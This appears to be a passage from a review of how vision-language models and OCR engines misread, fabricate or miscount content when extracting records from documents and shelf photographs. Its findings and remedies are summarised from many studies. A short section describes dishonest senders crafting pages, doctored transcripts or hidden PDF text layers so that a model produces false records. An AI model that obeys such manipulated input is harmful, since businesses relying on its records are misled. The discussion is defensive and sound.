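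When olmOCR-2, a specialized VLM, got a shuffled word wrong, it wrote the original word 59% of the time. The figure was 27% for Qwen3.5-4B and 0% for Gemini 3 Flash and both traditional engines. But errors on shuffled words were rare. olmOCR-2 got 4.8% of shuffled words wrong, so it restored the original for about 2.8% of them, or just over one per page. Qwen3.5-4B restored about one word every three pages.

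Most of the additional errors were in unaltered words. On pages with shuffled words, olmOCR-2's error rate on the unaltered words rose from 0.42% to 3.76%, or about 19 more errors per page, compared with two in the shuffled words. The same rate rose by a factor of 7.3 for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only from 0.35% to 0.41% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the rewriting of altered words and the errors in untouched words share a mechanism, since models that rewrite more also tend to make more of these errors. But the error count includes missing words, so skipped lines could also explain the pattern. If an odd string made a model skip a line, errors would rise among both altered and untouched words. Under either explanation, a checker who inspects only the strange-looking rows of an inventory could miss most of the errors that those rows cause.

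### Where the rewriting happens

To study the internals of Qwen3-VL-4B, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each English page and asked the model to read it. The model restored 4.9% of the shuffled words and 6.0% of the words with look-alike letters. It restored none of the random strings, which don't resemble any particular word.

The language model in Qwen3-VL-4B has 36 layers, which process the input one after another. The researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, to compare the model's internal vectors for the original and altered pages at the last token before the answer. The similarity was above 0.999 up to layer 12 and then fell. In the last layer it was 0.60 for shuffled words, 0.47 for look-alike letters and 0.32 for random letters.

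The model also gave the altered word more attention than the original in both early and late layers. For shuffled words, it gave about twice as much in some layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the change but restores the original word if the two words' internal vectors stay close. The model restored 19 of the roughly 100 shuffled words in the quarter with the highest similarity in the last layer, and only one of the rest.

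The similarity between the two pages' last-layer vectors is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems. The last layer leads directly to the answer, so if the model is about to write "standard" for both pages, its vectors there will be similar. The similarity could therefore be a consequence of the decision to rewrite, not its cause. Changing the vector and checking whether the output changes would be a better test.

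The model also restored longer shuffled words less often. It restored 8% to 10% of words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. By the rule of three, the true rate for those longer words could still be as high as about 2%, so the sharp cutoff that Lee and colleagues describe may be partly due to chance.

About 4% of the answers for altered words were unrelated to the highlighted word. Most of these were prominent words from elsewhere on the page. For example, in a list of audiobooks about the keto diet, the model answered "keto" when the highlighted word had been "health" before it was altered. The model also gave unrelated answers for 2.8% of the unaltered words, so the alterations explain only part of this problem. In an inventory, the same mistake would put a real value from one row into another, where it would look plausible.

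Lee and colleagues reduced rewriting by warning two models about typos and telling them not to correct anything, which lowered the harm from the alterations by roughly 30% to 50%. But the warning raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. For that model, the instruction reduces overall errors only if more than about 38% of pages are as garbled as the shuffled ones. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold is about 20%. Most businesses receive far cleaner pages than that.

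Larger models weren't clearly better at handling the alterations. In both model families tested at several sizes, the alterations harmed the version with 2 billion parameters less than the largest one, which had 27 or 30 billion.

### Pages without familiar words

FaithC4 leaves most of each page intact, so a model can still use the context. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, removed that help by filling whole pages with random strings of letters. They measured precision, the share of the output that matches the page:

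| System | Ordinary English | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, lowest image detail | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| MonkeyOCR 3B | 97.4% | 80.0% |
| PaddleOCR-v5 (traditional) | 94.4% | 89.5% |

The traditional engine lost 5 points, while the models that go directly from image to text lost between 17 and 68. (The comparison rests on one traditional engine, because the only other pipeline in the test treated the whole page as a single box and failed even on ordinary text.)

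The results for DeepSeek-OCR also show the effect of image detail. This model compresses a page into very few visual tokens, and the researchers varied the number. On random letters, its precision rose from 20% at the lowest setting to 42% and then 62%. The researchers also replaced some words with absurd ones, such as "Speaker" with "Squeaker", which the model read as "Square". These replacements lowered precision by 11 points at the lowest setting but by less than one point at the highest of the three. So the model relies more on its language prior when it gets less detail from the image, and a sharper scan or a closer crop should reduce rewriting.

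Models may rely more on expected spelling than on expected word order. Karamolegkou and colleagues scrambled Ancient Greek and Arabic text and rendered it as page images. When they reordered the words but left each word intact, the character error rates of the five VLMs rose by at most 0.6 points in Greek and 1.7 in Arabic. When they scrambled the letters as thoroughly as possible, the rates rose by 13 to 42 points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic. The error rates of the traditional engines rose by at most about 6 points in either language.

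These drops don't prove that the models were guessing from their language priors. A model might also misread an unfamiliar sequence of letters because it has rarely seen one. To tell these apart, Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much the image contributed to each token that three of the models wrote for real scans. They ran each model with and without the image, keeping the prompt and the preceding output the same, and calculated the *image gain* of each token $t$:

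$$\text{gain}(t) = \log p(t \mid \text{image, prompt}) - \log p(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

A gain near zero means that the model would have been about as likely to write the token without seeing the page. When olmOCR-2 wrote the wrong word in Greek, the median gain was 0.17, so the image made the token only about 1.2 times as likely. When it got only an accent wrong, the median gain was 1.40, a factor of about four. Its wrong words were therefore mostly guesses. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, with a median gain of 1.97 for wrong words and 1.30 for wrong accents, so its wrong words came largely from misreading the image. In Arabic, all three models had a lower median gain for wrong words than for smaller errors.

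A detector based on image gain would therefore work better for some models than for others. It would also flag many correct tokens, because much of any text is predictable. In Greek, the median gain for Qwen3-VL-8B's correct tokens was only 0.45.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried to make the models depend more on the image. One method, M3ID, favors tokens that are more likely with the image than without it. It lowered the median character error rates of two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points on Greek, but raised them by 7.8 and 2.9 points on Arabic. Another method, VCD, which compares the clean image with a noisy one, helped on Arabic and had no clear effect on Greek.

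A language model also corrected the finished transcripts without seeing the page. This helped four of seven systems in Greek and harmed six of seven in Arabic. Such a corrector applies another language prior, so it can fix obvious misspellings but can also rewrite the text further. A business should test any of these methods on its own documents before using it.

### Filling gaps that cannot be read

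*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced KIE-HVQA, a 400-item test of how models handle partly or completely hidden text, based on identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions. The researchers blurred or covered some characters in each answer. The model should copy clear characters, include damaged but recognizable ones and mark them as doubtful, and leave a gap for characters that nobody could identify.

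One question asks how much carbohydrate a food contains, but the second digit of the answer is covered, leaving "5_.1g". A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "54.1g". In another example, GPT-4o answered "224mg" without noting that part of the number was hidden.

He and colleagues score each answer by its similarity to the correct one, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer string. GPT-4o averaged 30.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0%, and a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task 58.1%. Much of GPT-4o's low score probably comes from the unusual answer format, which the trained model had practiced. GPT-4o did nearly as well as the trained model on ordinary text-reading tests but scored only 22.8% here on clear characters, so its average doesn't mean that it fabricated 70% of its answers.

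The results also list identical scores for two Qwen2.5-VL models of very different sizes, which looks like a copying error. The trained model started from a small Qwen2.5-VL, so this makes it hard to tell how much the training improved it.

Deciding which characters are legible is also difficult. For part of the data, GPT-4o and the largest Qwen2.5-VL model judged whether each damaged character was visible, and a person decided only when the models disagreed. The models were shown each character in isolation, which sensibly kept them from guessing it from the rest of the word. But this check would accept any error that both models made, and GPT-4o was also tested on data it had helped to label.

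Still, the experiment suggests that models can learn to leave gaps. He and colleagues first trained their model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for handling clear and damaged characters correctly. The model's scores on standard reading tests barely changed.

Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, did nearly the opposite and trained a model to use context to work out text that is blurred or tiny. On 8,398 noisy images from real videos, Hawkeye matched much larger VLMs, and it outperformed them on text no more than 20 pixels high. Guessing from context makes sense for smart glasses, where a good guess at a street sign is more useful than a blank, but it would be a bad choice for batch numbers, where a plausible guess can be worse than an empty field.

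In *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared models on DocHallu, their benchmark of 2,671 pairs of original and damaged document images. Every model reported information that the damaged image didn't support. The models did worse on numbers than on text, probably because context often reveals a missing letter but rarely a missing digit.

They looked for the source of these errors with *activation patching*, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another and seeing how the output changes. They linked the fabricated values mainly to errors in the vision encoder, which the text decoder can then amplify.

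This fits with the evidence on language priors. The encoder may turn a stain into a vector similar to a digit's, in which case the language model gets no signal that anything is missing and outputs the most likely digit. That could also explain why the VLMs in the Uruguayan archive study invented text even when the prompt told them to mark unreadable passages, since an instruction to mark illegible text or leave it blank works only if the model detects that the text is illegible.

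Hwang and colleagues also used a language model to filter out fabricated values afterwards, which cut exposure to them by 36% on average and 88% at best. A filter's usefulness also depends on how many correct values it removes, since one that rejected everything would cut exposure by 100%.

### When the image and a transcript conflict

Some systems give a VLM both the image and a transcript from a separate OCR engine. The transcript can help with small print, but the model has to resolve any conflicts between the two. In *The Legal OCR Trust Gap*, Mahfouz tested how Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and InternVL3 (8 billion) handle such conflicts in contracts, scanned forms and Korean criminal cases.

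On 217 contract items, accurate transcripts raised Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points and InternVL's by 30.4. Mahfouz then changed three characters in their numerical clauses, so the transcripts conflicted with the images. The gains were almost the same, at 10.1 and 29.5 points. Mahfouz concludes that the models treat even a doctored transcript as authoritative.

The equal gains show that the models didn't rely less on a transcript when it contained wrong numbers, but they are weaker evidence that the models copied those numbers. Answering with false numbers should have lowered accuracy, so many of the altered numbers may have been in clauses that didn't affect the answers. The share of altered numbers that appear in the output would measure copying more directly.

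Transcripts also did harm. Qwen's accuracy fell by 8.5 points on the items it had answered correctly from the image alone, and rose by 38.6 points on the others. Some drop is inevitable on items that were already right, because their accuracy can only fall. But on the scanned forms, accurate transcripts lowered overall accuracy by 5.2 points. On the Korean cases, Qwen often switched to English when given a transcript, even though the transcript was in Korean.

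The models ignored scrambled transcripts of the forms but still relied on contract transcripts that had a few wrong characters. If this holds generally, a transcript is most likely to mislead a model when it is nearly right, as when an OCR engine misreads 10 as 70.

Mahfouz traced the switch to English to four attention heads in Qwen's first two layers. Attention heads are small components that control which parts of the input the model uses. Disabling these four restored much of the Korean output in a test with 30 items, but the same fix didn't work on InternVL. Someone who changes models would therefore have to look for the cause again.

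These weaknesses matter more when someone else controls the page. For example, a supplier writes the delivery note that a warehouse's model reads, and may profit if the model misreads it. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that when researchers cut up or overlapped text in ways that people can still read, VLMs often produced unrelated output. So a model can produce a false record from a page that looks normal to a person. Many PDFs also contain a hidden text layer, which the sender can change so that it doesn't match the visible page.

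Error rates from random damage don't apply to documents from a dishonest sender, who can choose a page that causes the desired error. Making the transcript from the image is safer than accepting the sender's text layer. It is also safer to have a person compare the record with the visible page when a false entry would do serious harm.

### From altered text to filled-in forms

Most of these experiments use artificial damage, and most of the models are small. FaithC4 is also a poor match for an inventory because it changes only words made entirely of letters, leaving quantities, dates and mixed codes such as "4471-B" unchanged.

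Lee and colleagues tested codes separately, on 150 real documents about product compliance. The models had to find Amazon's ten-character product codes, such as B0CNSR37BD, which are as unpredictable as random letters. Five small VLMs that worked directly from the images had a median $F_1$ score of 68.6%. Systems that first transcribed the pages and then passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median of 93.5%. But Claude is much more capable than the five small models, so some of the gap may be because it is better at recognizing which strings are product codes.

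The systems that random letters harmed most in FaithC4 also tended to do worst on the codes, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across 12 systems. Results on the artificial pages therefore partly predict results on real ones. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, was in the middle of the range on FaithC4 but came last on the codes, with an $F_1$ of 35%.

A model also has more chances to invent or omit something when filling in a form than when copying text, because it has to decide which fields have a value. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) ran four large commercial models three times each on 200 unaltered handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. Annotators labeled each field as clear, hard to read but recoverable, or absent from the page.

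| Model | Absent fields filled in | Clear fields left blank | Hard fields left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 7.4% | 11.3% | 22.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.7% | 14.2% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.1% | 11.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.7% | 10.5% | 19.9% |

All four models invented values for absent fields and skipped more than a tenth of the clear fields, so using a large model doesn't prevent either failure. They left more fields blank when the handwriting was difficult, and each of those blanks is a dropped value because a person had been able to read the field. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 left the fewest difficult fields blank, but they filled in about twice as many absent fields as the other two models. Someone who chose a model because it fills in more of the difficult fields would therefore also get more fabricated values.

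## Experiments on listing and counting objects in images

To inventory a shelf from a photograph, a model has to find each object, name it and write one entry for it, because there is no text to copy. Researchers study this with drawings that contain a known number of objects and with photographs in which people have marked the objects.

Shi and colleagues, who also proved that outputs alone can't certify a record, ran the largest set of experiments. They made 67,364 calls, mostly to GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1,746 images.

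### A correct list with wrong totals

One experiment used 50 drawn scenes, each with 121 to 200 small shapes of five kinds. The task was to list every shape with its kind and position, and to give a total for each kind. The positions made it possible to match each entry to a particular shape.

For a scene with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 and nothing else, but the totals in the same answer added up to 188. GPT-6.1 wrote a perfect list for 20 of the 50 scenes, and its totals were wrong for 19 of those. Sonnet 5.5 wrote a perfect list for 39 scenes, and its totals were wrong for all 39.

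An inventory that used the totals for the first scene would list 15 objects too many, although the model had found everything. Software that counts the rows avoids this error. The table shows the average count error per scene, which is the sum of the differences from the true number for all five kinds of object.

| Prompt | Where the count comes from | GPT-6.1 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals before list | The model's totals | 10.8 | 35.0 |
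| Totals before list | Rows counted by software | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| List before totals | The model's totals | 10.1 | 18.5 |
| List before totals | Rows counted by software | 1.6 | 5.4 |

Counting the rows in the same answers reduced the error by 71% to 84%. Asking three times and taking the median of the totals reduced it by only 23% for GPT-6.1 and 1% for Sonnet 5.5.

Most of Sonnet's remaining error came from calling 258 rotated squares "diamonds", although the prompt listed the allowed names. When the software treated "diamond" as "square", the error fell from 5.4 to 0.4. The same problem could occur in a warehouse if a model writes "jubilee clip" and the stock system lists only "hose clamp".

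Gemini 3.8's counts were much less accurate when taken from its rows than from its totals. At its lowest reasoning setting, many rows in its long lists named no kind of shape, and some repeated a position. With the totals-first prompt, the error was 45.7 from its totals and 129.0 from its rows.

Software can detect this kind of breakdown without access to the image. Shi and colleagues flag a list if more than 10% of its rows lack a valid kind, more than 10% of its positions are repeats, its length is less than half or more than one and a half times the stated total, or the output stopped at the length limit. These checks flagged 45 of Gemini's 50 lists and none of the list-first answers from the other two models. Switching to Gemini's default setting, which uses more reasoning, reduced the share of flagged lists from 90% to 12%. Using the stated totals in place of flagged lists reduced Gemini's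 count error from 52.8 to 24.5, which is still far above the errors of the other two models.

Gemini left out a shape's kind more often when the previous row had the same kind. Asking it to scan the scene row by row, which mixes the kinds, cut its count error by 60%, while grouping the shapes by kind increased the error. Shops usually place identical products side by side, so even a row-by-row list of a shelf would contain long runs of the same product.

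### Why the totals go wrong

Earlier models had trouble counting shapes in much simpler drawings. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on drawings that contained one, two or three kinds of shape, with up to 20 of each kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 58% of the counts exactly right with one kind, 54% with two and 30% with three. GPT-4o got 44%, 39% and 23%.

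Guo and colleagues conclude that models count a single kind of shape reliably but fail on mixtures. However, an accuracy of 44% or 58% on a single kind is not reliable, and the drawings with three kinds also contain about three times as many shapes, so crowding could explain some of the drop. Newer models do far better. Shi and colleagues found that on drawings with 15 to 80 shapes of five kinds, GPT-6.1's total across all kinds was off by only 0.6 per image.

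The gap in accuracy between lists and totals seems to depend on whether an image mixes several kinds of object. On photographs that each show one kind of object, with 44 objects on average, the totals of GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 were about as accurate as their lists. On the drawings with five kinds of shape and 48 shapes on average, counting the rows of the list instead of using the total cut the error by 44% for GPT-6.1 and by 98.5% for Sonnet 5.5. Photographs and drawings also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing kinds.

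Two groups of researchers looked inside models to find where counting fails. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch to count black stones in pictures of Go boards. The training pictures had at most 49 stones, but the model also learned to count up to 99 characters in text, so it had practiced with the numbers from 50 to 99 without ever seeing pictures of that many stones.

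The model's counting accuracy fell to zero on boards with 50 or more stones, although it still counted up to 99 characters in text perfectly. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal values, to detect whether each point of the board held a black stone. Adding up the probe's detections gave the right count for boards with as many as 120 stones. The model could also tell whether a board and a piece of text contained the same number of items, with an accuracy above 70% for most numbers from 50 to 99, where guessing would give 50%. Its internal values therefore contained the locations of the stones and some information about how many there were, but the model couldn't produce the number.

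Pang and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-32B, a large open model, fails mainly at the same step. This may also help explain why lists are more accurate than totals, because a model that lists objects one at a time never has to produce a large number. But current commercial models were trained on far more pictures and numbers than the small model, so their totals could be wrong for other reasons.

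El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, tested four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on drawings of one to nine objects. Their probes could often read the correct count from a model's internal values even when the model's answer was wrong. The correct count became readable in earlier layers than the model's answer did.

To test whether these internal values affect the answer, the researchers shifted them from the pattern for the wrong count toward the pattern for the right one. In the best case, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, while random shifts did not help. This shows that the values influence the answer, but because the researchers used the true count to choose the shift, it is weaker evidence that the model already had the right count. Shifts toward other wrong counts would have been a more informative control than random ones.

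They also trained a probe to predict when an answer was wrong. When the probe predicted an error, they told the model that its answer was "definitely wrong" and asked again. This raised accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points. InternVL2-4B improved the most, from 34.6% to 50.2%.

For that model, asking again about every image did just as well, at 50.9%. The probe mattered more for the smaller InternVL2-1B on the same drawings. Asking that model again about every image lowered its accuracy from 26.5% to 23.5% because it abandoned correct answers, whereas asking again only when the probe predicted an error raised its accuracy to 31.8%. The method requires access to a model's internal values, so a business can't use it with a model it reaches only through an API.

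### Expected numbers in place of visible ones

The language prior also affects counts. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, each with a normal picture and a copy edited to change the number of some part, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. They asked people and 16 VLMs to count that part and choose from four answers.

People were right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the edited ones, while the models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% to 49.5%. In 77% of the wrong answers on edited pictures, the models gave the usual number, so most of these errors weren't ordinary miscounts. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right.

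The models gave the usual number more often when the edit had removed parts (64% to 67% of the time) than when it had added some (22% to 36%). This matters for inventories because people count stock partly to find missing items. If a case normally holds 12 bottles and one is gone, a model may well write 12. The edited pictures show things like animals, vehicles and logos, so the rate for cases of bottles could be quite different. Even within the test, models gave the usual number for 73% of the edited insects but only 9% of the edited houses.

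Simple remedies had small effects. Telling the models that some images had unrealistic counts raised accuracy on edited pictures by 4.3 points. Blurring everything except the counted parts, which makes the animal or object harder to recognize, raised it by the same amount. Replacing a word such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the expected count seems to come from recognizing the picture. The main tests ran with reasoning switched off, but switching it on added only 3.8 points for the four models that Alzahrani and colleagues tried.

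A company that tests a model only on photographs of full cases could not detect this problem, because the expected number is also the correct one. The test photographs need to include incomplete cases.

### Objects missing from the list

Counting the rows only helps if the list is nearly complete, and on real images it often isn't. Shi and colleagues repeated the list experiment on 30 aerial photographs and 50 document pages. On average, the photographs had 71 objects of about three kinds, and the pages had 25 layout elements.

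| Share of true objects in the list | Aerial photographs | Document pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 88% | 87% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 68% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.8, lowest setting | 26% | 68% |

With GPT-6.1, counting the rows instead of using the totals didn't reduce the error on either set. With Sonnet 5.5, it reduced the error from 45.8 to 39.7 per aerial photograph and from 8.6 to 6.9 per page.

Switching from the stated total to the number of rows can change the error by no more than the difference between them. If a model lists nine pallets and gives the total as ten, switching changes the error by at most one, however many pallets there are. For GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5, the totals and rows differed by at most 7.4 per image on average, while the errors were as high as 46, so most of the missing objects were missing from both the rows and the totals. Software can calculate this difference without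 knowing the true count, so a business can tell in advance when counting the rows won't help much.

Enlarging parts of an image can help a model find small objects. Shi and colleagues cut photographs from FSC-147, a collection for counting many similar objects, into four overlapping quarters, enlarged each quarter and sent it to the model in a separate call. Sonnet 5.5's count error fell by 70% on the one-third of images with the smallest objects, but GPT-6.1's rose by 78% on the one-third with the largest.

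The increase probably occurred because the quarters overlapped by only 10% of their side, which is less than the width of many large objects, so some objects weren't whole in any quarter. In a similar test on screenshots, a model was 16 to 42 percentage points less likely to report an object if a cut ran through it. Crops of a shelf should therefore overlap by at least the width of the largest product.

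Other common remedies helped little. On the drawings, telling the models not to miss anything had no measurable effect, and neither did overlaying a grid for GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5, which already gave accurate positions. Asking a model to review its own list brought no net gain on screenshots, because it confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate. On FSC-147, this review did improve the results of two of the three models.

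More reasoning can make a model fabricate entries. On 20 screenshots, GPT-6.1 produced 16.3 more false entries per screen at its default reasoning setting than at its lowest, and it missed at least as many objects.

### When to delete an unconfirmed entry

Suppose that a second report doesn't confirm some of the entries in a list. Deleting them removes fabricated entries but also drops real ones. If $k$ entries are unconfirmed and a share $p$ of them are real, deletion removes $k(1-p)$ fabricated entries and creates $kp$ dropped ones. The number of errors changes by

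$$kp - k(1-p) = k(2p-1)$$

so deletion helps if fewer than half of the unconfirmed entries are real. It doesn't matter whether the second report comes from the same model, another model or a closer view. If the list contains the same product twice, deleting one copy drops nothing, so that copy doesn't count as real here.

The threshold changes if one kind of error is worse. If a fabricated entry costs $c_F$ and a dropped one costs $c_D$, deletion pays when

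$$p < \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_D}$$

If a dropped entry in a medicine inventory is nine times as bad as a fabricated one, deleting unconfirmed entries is worthwhile only if fewer than one in ten of them are real.

Shi and colleagues tested the rule on 54 combinations of images, model and second report. Deleting unconfirmed entries reduced the number of errors in 40 of them. It reduced the number in all nine combinations on SKU-110K, a collection of photographs of retail shelves, but increased it in seven of nine on FSC-147. The table shows the average results per image for deleting unconfirmed entries from GPT-6.1's lists.

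| Images | Second report | Entries deleted | Of these, real | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail shelves | GPT-6.1 again | 33.9 | 0.5 | −32.9 |
| Retail shelves | Sonnet 5.5 | 153.8 | 43.1 | −67.7 |
| Retail shelves | Gemini 3.8 | 113.8 | 22.8 | −68.2 |
| FSC-147 | GPT-6.1 again | 2.8 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| FSC-147 | Sonnet 5.5 | 22.6 | 20.1 | +17.5 |
| FSC-147 | Gemini 3.8 | 27.3 | 24.5 | +21.8 |

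The models' errors on FSC-147 were mostly missed objects and seldom invented ones. GPT-6.1 found many objects that the other two models didn't, so deleting the objects that Gemini 3.8 didn't confirm raised errors from about 30 to 52 per image.

The shelf results look better than they would be for an inventory. The models had to draw a box around each product, and an entry counted as real only if the overlap between its box and the true box was at least 75% of the total area they covered. A box of the right size but shifted left by 15% of its width scores 74% and fails. The product then counts as both a fabricated entry and a dropped one, although a stock count would accept it. Some of the "false" entries were probably real products with badly placed boxes, and deleting them would make an inventory less accurate.

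The combined number of errors can fall even as a list becomes nearly useless. Keeping only the entries that appeared in all three of Sonnet 5.5's calls, with their positions averaged, cut its errors on shelves from 217 to 149 per photograph, but the resulting list matched only 8.4% of the products. An empty list has no fabricated entries, so its number of errors equals the number of products in the photograph. Evaluating this rule therefore requires recall as well as the combined number of errors.

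A smaller test on 30 shelf photographs required only 50% overlap and used four crops of each photograph for the second report. Deleting the entries that the crops didn't confirm reduced errors by 45.5% for GPT-6.1 and 36.6% for Sonnet 5.5, but raised them by 37.9% for Gemini 3.8. More than 60% of Gemini's unconfirmed entries were real. Whether to delete unconfirmed entries therefore depends on the model, even for one kind of image.

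Checking a few images helps to decide whether to delete. Shi and colleagues estimated $p$ from five images with known answers, and this correctly predicted whether deletion would help on the rest 83% of the time. A fixed rule of deleting everywhere except on FSC-147 was right 85% of the time, and following that rule unless the five images clearly contradicted it was right 87% of the time. When $p$ was close to one half, the estimate from five images was no better than chance, but the choice then makes little difference.

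A business can estimate $p$ in the same way by looking up the unconfirmed entries from a few photographs. It could also have a person check every unconfirmed entry, which would remove the fabricated ones without dropping any real ones. For GPT-6.1 on shelves, the person would check about 34 entries per photograph if the second call is to GPT-6.1, or 154 if it is to Sonnet 5.5.

### An alarm tested on clicks

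Shi and colleagues also tested using disagreement between two answers to flag clicks for review. A model received a screenshot and an instruction, such as to choose a menu item, and returned the point to click. The second answer came from either another call to the same model or a different model. For the different model, they used Gemini 3.8 to check GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5 to check Gemini 3.8. An answer went to review if the two points were more than 1.5% of the image's longer side apart.

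The counts in this table follow from the percentages that they report for 260 clicks.

| Model | Wrong clicks | Same model: flagged | Of these, wrong | Different model: flagged | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 23 | 11 | 4 | 37 | 14 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 45 | 23 | 16 | 56 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 71 | 25 | 19 | 56 | 37 |

A second call to GPT-6.1 caught 17% of GPT-6.1's wrong clicks and raised seven false alarms, while Gemini 3.8 caught 61% and raised 23. Among the clicks that raised no alarm, 7.6% were wrong with the second GPT-6.1 call and 4.0% with Gemini.

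Much of the difference arises because a different model disagrees more often. When Shi and colleagues adjusted the distance so that both alarms flagged about 18 of GPT-6.1's clicks, Gemini caught nine of the 23 errors and the second GPT-6.1 call caught six. With so few errors, that gap could be due to chance. But no setting of the same-model alarm brought the error rate among accepted clicks below 7.0%, because the two GPT-6.1 calls agreed on the same wrong point for 83% of the model's errors.

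The same-model alarm improved when each call first chose a point on the whole screen and then looked at an enlarged crop around it. It then caught 50% of GPT-6.1's remaining errors, compared with 70% for the alarm that used a different model. Enlargement also raised Gemini 3.8's share of correct clicks from 64.5% to 87.5% on a subset of 200 harder screenshots.

In a larger test of 600 clicks, GPT-6.1 with enlargement missed 82 targets. A vote among three such attempts by GPT-6.1 missed 76, and a vote among one attempt each by GPT-6.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 missed 74. The misses fell to 56 when Gemini 3.8 also scored the three candidate points and compared them where they differed. In 43 of those 56 cases, none of the three models had found the target, so a better method of choosing among their answers would not have helped.

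The rates from the click test don't carry over to inventories. Every instruction in that test had a target, and the model gave a single answer, which a second model could contradict. On a shelf, both models often leave out the same product, so comparing their lists doesn't reveal the omission. Of the objects that GPT-6.1 missed in all three of its calls, one call to either of the other models found only 0.7% to 9% on shelves, aerial photographs and FSC-147, but 18% to 26% on document pages.

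## Errors found in real documents and in systems in use

Tests on archives and business paperwork are closer to real use than tests on altered pages and drawn shapes. They also give researchers less control, because someone usually has to establish the right answers by hand, and researchers can rarely tell from a wrong value what caused it.

### Typical pages and failed pages

The Uruguayan archive that Gardella and colleagues studied holds more than three million microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten reports by government agencies from the dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Human rights investigators use it to identify victims, so a changed name can do real harm. The test used 175 pages that Uruguay's national human rights institution had cleared for release. Because the archive is sensitive, Gardella and colleagues ran only systems that work on a local computer, which excluded the leading commercial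 models. They tested 14 VLM configurations and four traditional engines.

| System | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Qwen 3.6, without reasoning | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% |
| Surya-OCR (specialized VLM) | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
| DocTR (traditional) | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

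Qwen with reasoning is more than three times as accurate as DocTR by the median across pages, but DocTR is slightly better than Qwen by the mean. DocTR's mean is also better than those of nine of the 14 VLM configurations.

A rough calculation shows what such a gap could mean. A page whose text goes missing entirely has a CER of 100%. If all the other pages had the median CER, the share $f$ of lost pages would follow from

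$$100f + 1.72(1-f) = 11.17$$

This gives 9.6%, or 17 of the 175 pages. But CER has no upper limit, so the model could produce the same mean by repeating itself on a single page until that page's CER reached 1,655%. The median and mean therefore don't show whether 17 pages were ruined or only one. An auditor needs the CER of each page, or at least the number of pages above some threshold, such as 10%.

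A small sample can also miss the failed pages. If 9.6% of pages had failed, ten randomly chosen pages would include no failed pages 36% of the time. It takes 30 pages to bring that chance down to 5%.

Both kinds of failure occurred in the archive. Models left out text at the beginning, middle or end of a page, and some repeated text endlessly, often at long rows of dots. Printed forms use such rows to mark the space for an answer, so they could cause the same problem.

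Pages that fail this badly are usually too short or too long, so they are fairly easy to find. Smaller changes hardly affect the median or the mean. Some VLMs corrected the original's spelling inconsistently. Qwen with reasoning, for example, corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes". A preserved misspelling therefore doesn't prove that the model copied the rest of the page faithfully. Surya corrected less of the Spanish, but it often turned unclear Spanish words into English ones.

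The most harmful errors swapped one person's name for another's, or one country for another, mostly where the image was legible. The equivalent in a delivery record would be naming the wrong one of two regular suppliers, which a check against the list of approved suppliers would not catch. Gardella and colleagues suggest marking the names, dates and identifiers on each page in advance and scoring them separately.

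### Reading one line at a time

A model can't skip a paragraph if it receives the page one line at a time. Vesalainen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL and the dedicated text recognizer TrOCR line by line on about 10,000 lines of historical English print, after fine-tuning both on roughly 195,000 other lines. The character error rate was 0.60% for Qwen and 1.05% for TrOCR. Qwen got about one word in 40 wrong, and TrOCR about one in 26.

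Short lines, which give a model less context, were much harder to read. Qwen's word error rate was 9.2% on short lines and 2.3% on long ones, and TrOCR's rates were 15.3% and 3.6%. Most table cells and form fields are also short, so error rates measured on running prose may understate the errors in an inventory.

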